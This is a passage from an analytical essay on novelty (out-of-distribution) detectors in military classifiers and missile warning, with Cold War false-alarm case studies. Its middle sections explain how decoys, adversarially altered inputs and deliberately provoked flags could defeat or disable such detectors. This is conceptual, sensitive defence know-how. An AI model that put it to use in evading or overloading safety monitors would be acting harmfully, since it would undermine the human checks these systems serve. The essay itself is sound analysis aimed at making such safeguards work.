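| Rainey and colleagues | Ten MSTAR types, simulated with added noise | Real images of the same types | 16–32% flagged |
| Rainey and colleagues | Ten MSTAR types, simulated with added noise | Photographs and random noise | 100% flagged |
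| Shaya | 40 civilian types, 30 of them seen at the test angle | The ten types not seen at that angle | 89.5% named as one of the 30 (no detector) |

A simple check can partly make up for the angles missing from the library. An aircraft's crew normally knows the angle of its radar, so Shaya suggests that software compare it with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate type, and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This checks the operational design domain without a novelty score, but it would not expose a dummy tank seen from a familiar angle.

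### Why a good missile decoy defeats a novelty score

Decoys affect missile warning and missile defence differently. A warning satellite detects the heat of a launch, and any decoys on board are carried by a real missile. They can confuse the count of warheads, but they do not make the launch look like something else. A missile that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead is a more serious look-alike for a warning classifier, because its plume is practically the same in both cases.

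In missile defence, a classifier might have to distinguish warheads from the decoys and debris that travel with them through space. Governments publish few measurements of real warheads and decoys, so the argument here relies more on physics than on tests of detectors. Above the atmosphere, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead because gravity accelerates both equally. *Countermeasures* (2000), by a study group convened by the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT's Security Studies Program, concluded that any country able to build a long-range missile could also build countermeasures to defeat the American defence then planned. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) still treats countermeasures as an unresolved problem for interception in space, even against a small number of fairly unsophisticated missiles.

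Neither report is about novelty detectors, but the consequence for them is simple. Let m be everything the sensors measure about an object, and let s(m) be its novelty score. If a decoy is good enough that its measurements have the same distribution as a warhead's, then for every threshold t

P(s(m) > t | decoy) = P(s(m) > t | warhead)

If a decoy's measurements, m, have the same distribution as a warhead's, they are in-distribution even though the decoy belongs to a different class. The detector therefore flags decoys and warheads equally often, and its AUROC for telling them apart is exactly 0.5. This holds for any score that uses only m, including scores based on softmax, distances or ensembles.

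Real decoys are seldom perfect, and a second measurement can sometimes distinguish them from warheads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar measurement follows a bell curve for warheads and the same curve for decoys, shifted by 0.2 standard deviations. The best possible AUROC from that measurement is about 0.56. A second measurement on which the two curves are three standard deviations apart gives an AUROC of about 0.98 on its own. Adding it in effect turns the decoy from a near-OOD object into a far-OOD one, without changing the detector's formula.

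Air resistance can help distinguish light decoys from heavy warheads because it slows light objects more. But a warhead meets thick air only in the last minute or so of its flight, which leaves very little time to act. On the ground, an inflatable tank may look real on camera but lack the heat of an engine, unless the opponent has imitated that too.

*Countermeasures* also describes the reverse trick, in which the attacker disguises the warhead as a decoy. A detector trained on undisguised warheads might then flag the warhead along with every decoy. Defenders would learn they were facing something new, but not which object to shoot at.

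### Inputs altered to defeat the software

A decoy imitates a real object. An opponent can also alter an object or signal to exploit weaknesses in the classifier or detector. In laboratory studies, researchers raise or lower an image's novelty score by making changes that a person would hardly notice. The detector may then accept an unfamiliar image as familiar or flag a familiar one as unfamiliar.

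In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri and colleagues retested detectors that other researchers had designed to withstand deliberate changes to images. When they altered both familiar and unfamiliar images, almost all of the detectors did worse than random guessing, which means they tended to flag familiar images more than unfamiliar ones.

Developers can make a detector more resistant to altered images by training it on them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, recovered much of the lost performance this way on standard sets of small images. But such training covers only the kinds and sizes of alteration that developers include, and it often reduces accuracy on unaltered images. It also does not help against a good decoy, whose unaltered measurements look familiar to the detector.

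These experiments may overstate the danger in the field. The researchers usually know the detector in detail and change the digital image directly. An opponent normally controls only the object and its surroundings, and any change has to work despite distance, weather and an unknown viewing angle. But a military opponent may have years to prepare, and may capture or steal the software.

Detectors that keep learning while in use could give an opponent another way to deceive them. Yang and colleagues' method learns from images it classifies as unfamiliar, but some of these are familiar images that look odd. When they removed the training term that limits this contamination, average FPR@95 on four other image sets rose from 6.7% to 10.0%. Nobody was trying to mislead the detector in that experiment, and an opponent who supplied many of its inputs could probably do more harm. This is a good reason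 to keep a military detector fixed between approved updates.

### Provoking flags on purpose

If novelty flags can take a classifier out of service, an opponent may be able to disable it by triggering them, without having to fool it. This is much easier than avoiding a flag, which requires a close imitation of something familiar. The input only has to be strange, and detectors are best at catching plainly strange inputs. The detector that Rainey and colleagues tested flagged every photograph and every image of noise, so it would be very easy to trigger.

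Suppose a targeting classifier handles 1,000 inputs a day, its detector wrongly flags 5% of them, and the unit suspends the classifier on any day when flags exceed 10% of inputs. On a normal day there are about 50 flags. If an opponent adds 60 plainly strange objects, all of which are flagged, there are 110 flags among 1,060 inputs, or 10.4%, and the unit suspends the classifier, even though it may have been working well on the other 1,000. A stricter detector would make evasion harder, but the opponent would need fewer objects to force a suspension. At the false-alarm rates that Rainey and colleagues found on real radar images, the unit would suspend its classifier even if no opponent interfered.

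Withholding only the flagged answers limits the harm, since the classifier can still handle everything else. This works when a system judges one vehicle or one plume at a time, but not when it combines data from all its sensors into a single input, because interference with one radar could make the whole input look unfamiliar. An opponent could then blind the system just before an attack by disturbing only its most exposed sensor.

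If the classifier stays in use, the flags may also be useful to an opponent, because people have to check them and tend to stop taking alerts seriously after seeing many harmless ones. Sitaldin's *Relevance Detection of Unknown Classes through Cluster Distances* (2022), a master's thesis written with the Dutch research institute TNO, notes that most unknown objects a surveillance system encounters are harmless, but each may still take up an analyst's time. He trained a second stage to separate relevant unknowns from irrelevant ones, and it reached AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 when the relevant group was road vehicles and the irrelevant group was birds. Such a filter could remove many accidental alerts, but vehicles and birds are easy to tell apart, and an opponent who wanted to waste analysts' time would send something that looked like a vehicle.

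A sudden cluster of flags is also evidence that an opponent may be provoking them, so staff could check for jamming or decoys before they suspend the classifier. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, most people can only recommend a suspension. If the detector had the same limit, an opponent could not use it to switch the classifier off directly, but the official in charge would still have to find time to review the recommendation, perhaps in the middle of an attack.

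## Setting the threshold when real attacks almost never happen

A detector gives each input an unfamiliarity score, and engineers must choose the score above which it raises a flag. They usually run held-out familiar inputs through the detector and decide what share of them they can tolerate being wrongly flagged. To allow 5%, they set the threshold so that only the highest 5% of these scores lie above it. This method requires no examples of novel events, so engineers can use it when none are available, but it doesn't tell them how many novel events the detector will miss.

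Setting a threshold for a very low false flag rate takes a lot of data. If engineers want one wrong flag in 10,000 and have only 10,000 held-out inputs, the threshold depends on the one or two highest scores, and a single odd recording could change it a lot.

### The trade-off and the base rate

Suppose a warning system produces 1,000 candidate detections a day and a novel event comes once in 1,000 days. Suppose also that the detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 1.39 for novel ones. Its AUROC is then about 0.84, the same as Inkawhich found for held-out types of military vehicle.

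| False flag rate | Wrong flags | Novel events caught | Right flags per million flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 a day | 71% | 4 |
| 5% | 50 a day | 40% | 8 |
| 1% | 10 a day | 17% | 17 |
| 0.1% | 1 a day | 4.5% | 45 |
| 0.01% | 1 in ten days | 1% | 100 |

In 1,000 days the system handles a million detections, of which one is novel. With a false flag rate of 5%, the detector wrongly flags about 50,000 of the others. It has a 40% chance of flagging the novel one, so on average 0.4 flags are right, and 0.4 divided by 50,000 is 8 in a million. In general form,

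odds that a flag is right = odds that an input is novel × (catch rate / false flag rate)

This detector flags 40% of novel inputs (its catch rate) and 5% of familiar ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an input is novel by 0.40/0.05 = 8. That would be useful if novel events were common, but when the starting odds are one in a million, a flag raises them only to eight in a million.

Even if the threshold were raised until only one familiar input in 10,000 triggered a flag, almost all flags would be false. The detector in the table would catch only 1% of novel events at that threshold, and one flag in 10,000 would be right. Catching 40% would take a much better detector, with an AUROC of about 0.99, and about one flag in 250 would then be right. For half of all flags to be right at that catch rate, only four familiar inputs in 10 million could trigger a flag.

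*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes a similar trade-off in the decision to retaliate. A country can fail to respond to a real attack or respond to one that isn't happening, and Marsh argues that making one error less likely makes the other more likely. This is true only while the evidence stays the same, since better sensors or a better detector can reduce both errors.

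A detector can be useful even if few of its flags are right. At the 5% setting, staff would have to check about 125,000 flags for each novel event the detector caught. If each check took ten minutes, that would take roughly 21,000 hours, or ten years for one full-time analyst. A government might gladly accept that workload to stop one false report of nuclear attack. It is much less certain that an analyst would still look carefully at the hundred-thousandth flag after all the others had turned out to be harmless.

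### Launches at Buckley and conferences at NORAD

The workload depends heavily on where in the chain the detector sits. If it scores only confirmed missile launches, it has far fewer inputs. Hayes gives a figure of six to 20 launches in a quiet shift at Buckley, taken from a 2025 online video and not from an official record. If there are three shifts a day, that would mean 18 to 60 launches a day. With the same invented rates of detection and novelty, a 5% false flag rate would produce one to three wrong flags a day, and between one flag in 2,250 and one in 7,500 would be right. At a false flag rate of one in 10,000, a detector that still caught 40% of novel events would raise only two to six wrong flags in 1,000 days, and between 6% and 18% of its flags would be right. But a detector placed this late cannot flag a strange launch that an earlier stage has already dismissed as glare.

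The best public figures on the volume of ambiguous events in a real warning system are about 40 years old. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the US system for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). They explain that satellites detected heat sources, which the system compared with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. Other events in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar. The system had to be sensitive enough to miss no launches without overloading its staff, and the senators wrote that "achieving this balance is a continuing problem".

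This comparison works the opposite way to a novelty detector, since it draws attention to events that resemble something known. The number of events that people then had to judge is still a useful guide to what a warning centre can handle. They judged them in up to three stages:

- In a *missile display conference*, duty officers at the command posts evaluated the data.
- A *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began steps to protect the forces.
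- A *missile attack conference* would bring in the President. None had ever taken place when the senators reported in October 1980.

Marsh obtained the yearly counts from NORAD.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences to evaluate possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
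| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The Senate report supports these counts for 1979 and 1980 but has no figures for the other years. Its two figures for missile display conferences in 1979 match Marsh's. For the first half of 1980 it lists 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats, both of which fit within Marsh's totals for the whole year. Both sets of figures probably come from NORAD's records, so the match is better evidence that Marsh copied them correctly than that the records were right.

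According to Hart and Goldwater, every routine conference in 1979 and early 1980 followed either a real event that the sensors had picked up or a change to the sensors, so it would be a mistake to read the table as 18,000 false alarms. *Defensive Watch*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in February 1985, describes a missile display conference as part of the normal response to a foreign launch. The second column, which counts conferences on possible threats, is not a count of errors either. Marsh criticises an earlier study by Sennott and Crissey for treating these conferences as false alarms and using their growth to predict accidental war. She attributes the growth to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs of Staff for calling a conference. Two of these three causes are changes in the American system, so the number of alerts could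 have risen even if the Soviet Union had done nothing new.

Marsh is less reliable on the last column. She writes that in all six threat assessment conferences the sensor site had no sign of a launch, but her claim doesn't fit two of the four that Hart and Goldwater list from 1979 and 1980. In October 1979 a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit, which caused a false launch report. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) confirms that this warning came from a sensor. In March 1980 Soviet forces launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a White House memorandum written the next day, explains that launches from that area were not unusual, but the "fan" of one missile's track included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two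 conferences followed computing errors.

False alarms and wrong novelty flags need separate counts, as the March 1980 case shows. No attack was under way, but a novelty flag on that track would arguably have been right, since a familiar missile had done something unusual. The case also weakens one of Marsh's results. She counts six false alarms in six years, or one a year, and concludes that if a President were willing to retaliate on evidence from one type of sensor, accidental nuclear war could occur after as little as one year on average. At least one of the six was a correct detection of real missiles, and all six fell within three years, so the average is a poor estimate for any other period.

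In 1983 duty officers held about five conferences a week to evaluate possible threats. The illustrative detector, with 50 wrong flags a day, would produce a year's worth of such cases in just over five days. Hayes notes that no current equivalent of the NORAD counts is public, so outsiders cannot tell how much spare capacity a warning centre has today.

### What wrong alarms do to the people who receive them

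People who receive many false alarms may stop responding to them, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested this in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* by interrupting people during a demanding task with alarms that varied in reliability. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when half the alarms were true, they responded to about half. An operator who did the same with flags that were right eight times in a million would check one flag about every seven years.

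Having people check every flag may not be enough either, because people are worse at finding things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for particular objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Hospitals provide some of the best field data on how people respond to frequent false or unimportant alarms. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, filmed nurses for 210 hours and examined about 5,000 alarms. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had received more of these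 nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so part of the delay may have been good judgement by nurses who already knew why a monitor kept sounding.

Frequent false alerts may not always lead operators to ignore true ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined almost 500 automatic warnings that two aircraft might come too close, nearly half of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Often they had changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

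Controllers could do this because they were watching the same aircraft on their own displays and did not depend on the alert to notice a problem. This suggests that a warning operator should have the infrared data as well as the classifier's label and the flag. But an alert that is right about half the time is far more useful than any flag in the illustrative table, and controllers may not do as well with alerts that are almost always wrong.

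Nuclear warning provides little comparable evidence. In June 1980, a faulty circuit produced false signs of attack twice in four days. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started their engines both times, so the first false alarm did not stop them from acting on the second, but two false alarms are far fewer than thousands of wrong flags. Hart and Goldwater were more concerned about distraction. They found "an air of confusion" at the command posts after staff had decided that the first set of data was false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with false data. Frequent novelty flags might cause similar distraction and confusion even if operators continued to take every one seriously.

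### Theatre and strategic warning

The right threshold also depends on how much harm a wrong report would do and how long a check would take. The two American standards for missile reports differ for these reasons. In "theatre" warning, which covers short-range missiles in a region, speed comes before certainty, a policy that Strategic Command calls "assured" warning. On strategic warning, Hayes quotes Strategic Command as writing that there is "little room for error".

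A false theatre report may send troops to shelter for a few minutes, while a missed missile may kill them. The theatre system's rules also treat a miss as the worse error. A false report must be cancelled at once by data message and voice conference, but a missed missile counts as "mission failure". In strategic warning, a false report could contribute to a decision to launch nuclear weapons. Hayes doubts that the strategic standard is realistic, because information is normally degraded in practice. He thinks it may be misleading "if not delusional" to design a system that assumes information will be unambiguous.

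A theatre system should probably accept fewer novelty flags than a strategic one if each flag holds up a report while someone checks it. Suppose a missile takes five minutes to arrive and a check takes two. Every wrong flag on a real launch then uses up 40% of the time that troops have to take cover, all to prevent false reports that their commanders have already agreed to tolerate. Theatre operators would want either few flags or reports that go out at once with the flag attached. Strategic operators have more reason to hold back a doubtful report, so they could accept more flags, at least when a missile's flight time leaves time for a check and the harm from withholding a true warning is not too great.

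A single threshold at the control station would therefore suit at most one of the two systems. The software could calculate each score once and compare it with a separate threshold for each system. A fault in the sensors or the score would still affect both systems.

### Making flags easier to live with

Engineers can reduce the burden of flags without reducing their number, for example by grading them. In the illustrative system, scores above the 5% threshold could add a quiet mark to the operator's screen, and only scores above the 0.1% threshold would require a response. The operator would then have to respond to about one wrong flag a day, and could look at the other 49 when there was time. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested graded alarms that used colours or spoken words to show how likely a problem was. They found that the alarms could help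 people divide their attention between two tasks, and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

Grading gives the detector no new information, though. The upper threshold would catch only 4.5% of novel events, and about another 35% would receive just a quiet mark.

The three levels of conference are a human version of the same idea. In the seven years that Marsh covers, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats, and only six led to the next level. Practice became stricter after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. By 1985, Marsh writes, NORAD's commander would probably stop and look for a fault if the sensor site did not confirm a launch. None of the 659 conferences on possible threats from 1981 to 1983 led to a threat assessment conference. The stricter practice may have helped, but NORAD also repaired its equipment and software in those years, and the figures cannot show how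 quickly a real attack would have moved up the levels.

Another option is to group flags by cause. If 40 of the day's 50 flags come from one satellite facing a low sun, the software can show them as a single item, leaving the operator with 11 items instead of 50. This is likely to help a good deal, because wrong flags tend to come in clusters, but it can also hide a novel event in the same part of the sky. Grouping by appearance alone may also fail. In June 1980 one bad circuit sent different false missile counts to different command posts, so staff could have mistaken a single fault for several. Software that groups flags therefore needs a record of which reports passed through the same equipment.

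A flag can also change the display without requiring the operator to act. When an input is unfamiliar, the software might replace the 94% next to "missile launch" with a notice that nobody has tested the classifier on similar data. The operator then has no alarm to silence and no misleading percentage to rely on, but may overlook the change when busy. NORAD improved its own display similarly after June 1980. It had been sending the other command posts a constant test message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles, and a bad circuit had turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD replaced this with a message that reported only whether the communication line was working.

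Separate thresholds by region can correct uneven false flag rates. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 daily detections come from a clear region and 200 from a cloudy one. A single threshold might flag 1% of the first group and 21% of the second, for a total of 50 flags, 42 of them from the cloudy region. Operators would soon learn to disregard flags from that region. If engineers set each threshold from the region's own data, both regions could have a false flag rate of 5%. However, an event over the cloudy region would then have to be more unusual to raise a flag.

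Thresholds that vary with the alert level are harder to get right. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and found that lowering alert levels part of the time would reduce the risk, because each side would be less likely to mistake an ambiguous event for an attack. They cautioned that the effect on other risks, including deliberate attack, should be studied first. Theatre warning goes to a higher alert level in a crisis, when a site commander may drop the second release action.

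A crisis can change both how often novel events occur and how often the detector flags familiar ones by mistake. If novel events became 100 times as common, 800 of every million flags would be correct at the original 5% false flag rate. If jamming also raised that rate to 20%, only 200 of every million would be correct, and operators would face 200 wrong flags a day instead of 50. They would be under strong pressure to raise the threshold just as unfamiliar events became more likely. Engineers and commanders should therefore agree in peacetime on a threshold for each alert level and on who may change it.

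## How people recognised false warnings in the Cold War

An OOD detector would add to a check that people already make. Officers judge whether to believe a report of missile attack before anyone acts on it, and they have had to reject false reports many times. Five cases between 1960 and 1995 show why they did so. The three American cases are well documented, including in memoranda from the Secretary of Defense to the President. The Soviet and Russian cases rest mainly on later interviews and press accounts, so their details are less certain.

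### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, a new missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the warning system flagged them as a possible attack. NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, both treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, an official history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, attributes the doubt to the fact that the system had not predicted any points of impact. A later investigation identified the moon as the source, and engineers then improved the filters that remove unwanted echoes.

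A radar works out distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds to return, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*. An echo from the edge of the radar's estimated range, 2,500 nautical miles, would take about 0.03 seconds. The radar had therefore sent many more pulses before the moon's echo arrived. If it measured the delay from the latest pulse, the moon would have looked like a nearby object.

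Popular accounts are more dramatic. In Time's version, bombers wait on the runways while an engineer, woken from sleep, identifies the moon over the telephone. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports dozens of missiles and a maximum alert, and Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* reports nearly 1,000 missiles. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, adds that the system gave a 99.9% certainty of an attack. Wainstein and colleagues mention none of this, nor do they say how long the alarm lasted. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960* gives a figure of 20 minutes, but it also describes aircraft taking off and crews fuelling missiles, so it is a weak source for the timing.

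The radar had been in service for less than a week. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, Thule still lacked its tracking radar, which was supposed to reduce false alarms, and the site did not become fully automatic until the following January. As Ray summarises it, the Air Force's original requirement called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, with no mention of the moon.

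### Test data at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into NORAD's live missile-warning display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the official explanation, most of which Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, had written. The display showed more than 200 missiles on the way from submarines, and NORAD staff could not tell at once that the attack was spurious. But officers at SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from the sensors, and within a minute they had noticed that it did not match the warning from NORAD. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Brown put the time from the first alarm to a firm conclusion at less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment.

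NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) describes the usual story, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, as a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

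Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Fighters and the President's emergency command aircraft did take off, but the President was not aboard. Although Brown had a motive to reassure Carter, his version deserves more weight because he wrote it less than two weeks after the event and had access to the commands involved.

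### The failed chip

The false alarms of June 1980 came from the faulty circuit that put twos in place of zeros in NORAD's routine test messages. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, sets out the sequence on 3 June, counted from the first false display:

- *At the start*, SAC's display showed two missiles, and the count quickly jumped to 200.
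- *Within two minutes*, SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- *After six minutes*, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars.
- *After 12 minutes*, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.
- *After 32 minutes*, officers closed the threat assessment conference, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

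NORAD's own screen never showed an attack, because its data bypassed the faulty equipment. When SAC telephoned, NORAD could say at once that it had no sign of a launch.

Hart and Goldwater interviewed Air Force staff and found three reasons why the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were receiving very different numbers. By the senators' account, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the call set off other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It left the ground after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no attack.

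Engineers then added a program to catch the error if it recurred. It recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same arrangement to find the fault. The program did not identify the error at once, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes.

A well-known story may also be about June 1980. The former defence secretary Robert Gates describes in his memoirs how Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the President when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979. The details arguably fit 3 June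 better, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the false counts included 200 and 2,020. According to a later posting by the Archive, Odom also wrote that he had monitored the conference call on 3 June.

### A Soviet satellite alarm and a Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In later interviews he explained that he expected a real attack to be much larger, that he did not fully trust a system that had only recently entered service, and that operators who checked the satellite's images could see no missiles. He also said he had not been certain. Ground radars, which would have detected real missiles later in their flight, found none. By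 Petrov's accounts, he decided within minutes but waited roughly a quarter of an hour or more to learn that he was right. Investigators blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it. He had no authority to launch Soviet missiles, although some popular accounts say he refused to. More senior people would have decided how to respond, but his report still mattered a great deal because they would have had little time to question it.

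The Norwegian warning came from a real launch. On 25 January 1995, scientists fired a large research rocket from Andøya, off the coast of northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. They thought the track resembled a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion at high altitude. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Continued tracking showed, within about ten minutes by most accounts, that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

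The public evidence does not establish the popular claim that Yeltsin came within minutes of nuclear war. The briefcase lets a president confer with commanders and, if necessary, authorise a strike, so he can activate it without preparing to order one. The case still belongs with the Cold War alarms because Russia was using a warning system built in that period and had to judge an unfamiliar launch just as quickly.

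### What an OOD detector would have seen

Nobody has run an OOD detector on recordings of these events, so its likely response has to be inferred. The table assumes that the detector scores data directly from the sensors, before any later computer combines or forwards them.

| Case | What made people doubt the warning | What settled the matter, and when | Likely response of a detector on the sensor data |
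|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | The system predicted no points of impact | An investigation traced the echoes to the moon; no reliable timing | Probably a flag, if it received the full delay or the whole track |
| Test data, 1979 | Displays and sensors did not match | Working satellites and radars had detected nothing; six to eight minutes | Silence |
| Failed chip, 1980 | No sensor reports; illogical and conflicting counts | NORAD confirmed that the sensors had detected nothing; 32 minutes to close the conference on 3 June | Silence |
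| Sunlight, 1983 | Too few missiles; a new system; nothing visible in the images | Ground radars found nothing; roughly 15 minutes or more | Uncertain, because the glare resembled a launch |
| Research rocket, 1995 | A single rocket, on a track that had to be watched | The track led away from Russia; about ten minutes or less | Probably a flag, though not one that meant "harmless" |

In 1979 and 1980 the sensors were sending ordinary data, so a detector on those data should have stayed silent. But an operator could easily misread that silence. If a screen reported 2,020 missiles and a light beside it indicated that all inputs were familiar, the operator might take the light as support for the missile count, even though it referred only to the sensor data. Engineers could avoid this by attaching the novelty score to a particular sensor event, so that a missile count with no sensor event behind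 it would have no score.

In both cases, a classifier on the sensor data would have correctly reported no launches. The false warnings came from equipment further along the chain, and people found the errors by comparing that equipment's output with what the sensors had detected.

A second detector, placed on the data that reach the command posts' displays, would have had mixed results. The 1979 data imitated a real attack well. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that operators saw unmistakable signs of an all-out attack. A detector would probably have flagged both the 1979 data and data from a real attack, or neither.

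PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* contrasts the apparent randomness of the June 1980 numbers with the recognisable attack pattern of the year before. Every count that Brown listed for 3 June contained only twos and zeros, which is true of only 15 of the numbers from 1 to 9,999, or about one in 670. A detector that examined sequences of counts might have caught this, as well as the 220 missiles reported as landing without first being reported in flight. But engineers did not need a learned detector to catch these errors. After the June alarms, NORAD added programs that checked whether each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it. This check works whatever the numbers are, and it would not flag a true report of an unprecedented attack.

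The moon is a better case for novelty detection, although the result depends on what the detector received. If it received the true delay of 2.6 seconds, the echo was plainly far-OOD. If an earlier stage had already converted the delay into a false, short distance, a single echo might have looked normal, and only the lack of a missile-like track would have shown that it was unusual. The radar was also so new that engineers would have had only a few days of operational data from Thule to define "familiar". The detector would probably have flagged many harmless things that month, and the moon might not have stood out among them.

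A check on operating conditions looks more promising than a novelty score for catching the false alarm that sunlight caused in 1983. The Soviet satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. Engineers can calculate in advance when the sun, the clouds and a satellite will line up in a way that could cause glare, much as Shaya's suggested check compares a radar's angle with those in the library. A novelty detector might have flagged the glare if its training data had never included that alignment, but it might also have accepted the glare as a launch, because the system was designed to detect bright spots over missile fields.

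An out-of-distribution flag would have been correct in 1995, because the rocket was larger than those scientists had usually launched from Andøya and flew higher. But a submarine missile fired from nearby waters would also have been unfamiliar, so the flag could not have distinguished a research rocket from an attack. The Norwegian notice of the launch was the most useful information, and no analysis of the radar data could have replaced it.

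### Why a good record on false alarms is weak evidence about a real attack

Brown told Carter in 1979 that people at every level had shown good judgement, and assured him again in 1980 that the human safeguards had worked well. That is a fair description of what happened. People rejected all five false warnings, but these episodes cannot show whether the same people would have accepted a true one.

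Suppose a discerning officer rejects 95% of false warnings and accepts 90% of true ones, while a dismissive officer rejects every warning. The discerning officer has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of getting five false alarms right, and the dismissive officer has a 100% chance. A perfect record on five false alarms is therefore slightly stronger evidence that an officer is dismissive, and would miss every real attack, than that the officer is discerning.

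Real officers had reasons for their doubts, which is evidence that they did not dismiss every warning. SAC also started its bombers' engines in June 1980 before anyone had established whether the warning was real, so its staff were willing to take early precautions. But starting engines is easy to reverse, so it is little evidence of whether they would have told a president that an attack was real.

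Watch officers may tend to disbelieve warnings. A naval officer who had served in airborne nuclear command and control and a government scientist who worked on detecting nuclear explosions wrote about this in War on the Rocks. They describe a "predilection to seek harmless explanations" for warning signs, and they write that many operators do not believe in a surprise first strike. Exercises may reinforce this, because planners schedule them months ahead. The article offers professional judgement but no measurements of how strong the tendency is.

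On the morning of 7 December 1941, shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, two American radar operators in Hawaii picked up more than 50 aircraft 137 miles away, the largest group one of them had ever seen on the screen. He tested the equipment, found no fault and reported the contact, but headquarters told him the aircraft were friendly bombers. The operators had, in effect, correctly flagged the contact as novel and ruled out a sensor fault, but someone higher in the chain of command dismissed the warning.

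A novelty detector could make it easier to dismiss a real warning. An officer who already doubts a warning could take a flag from the detector as proof that the classifier is wrong, although an unprecedented attack might well trigger the same flag. Defense Secretary Harold Brown raised a related concern in June 1980, when he told President Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one "to be ignored".

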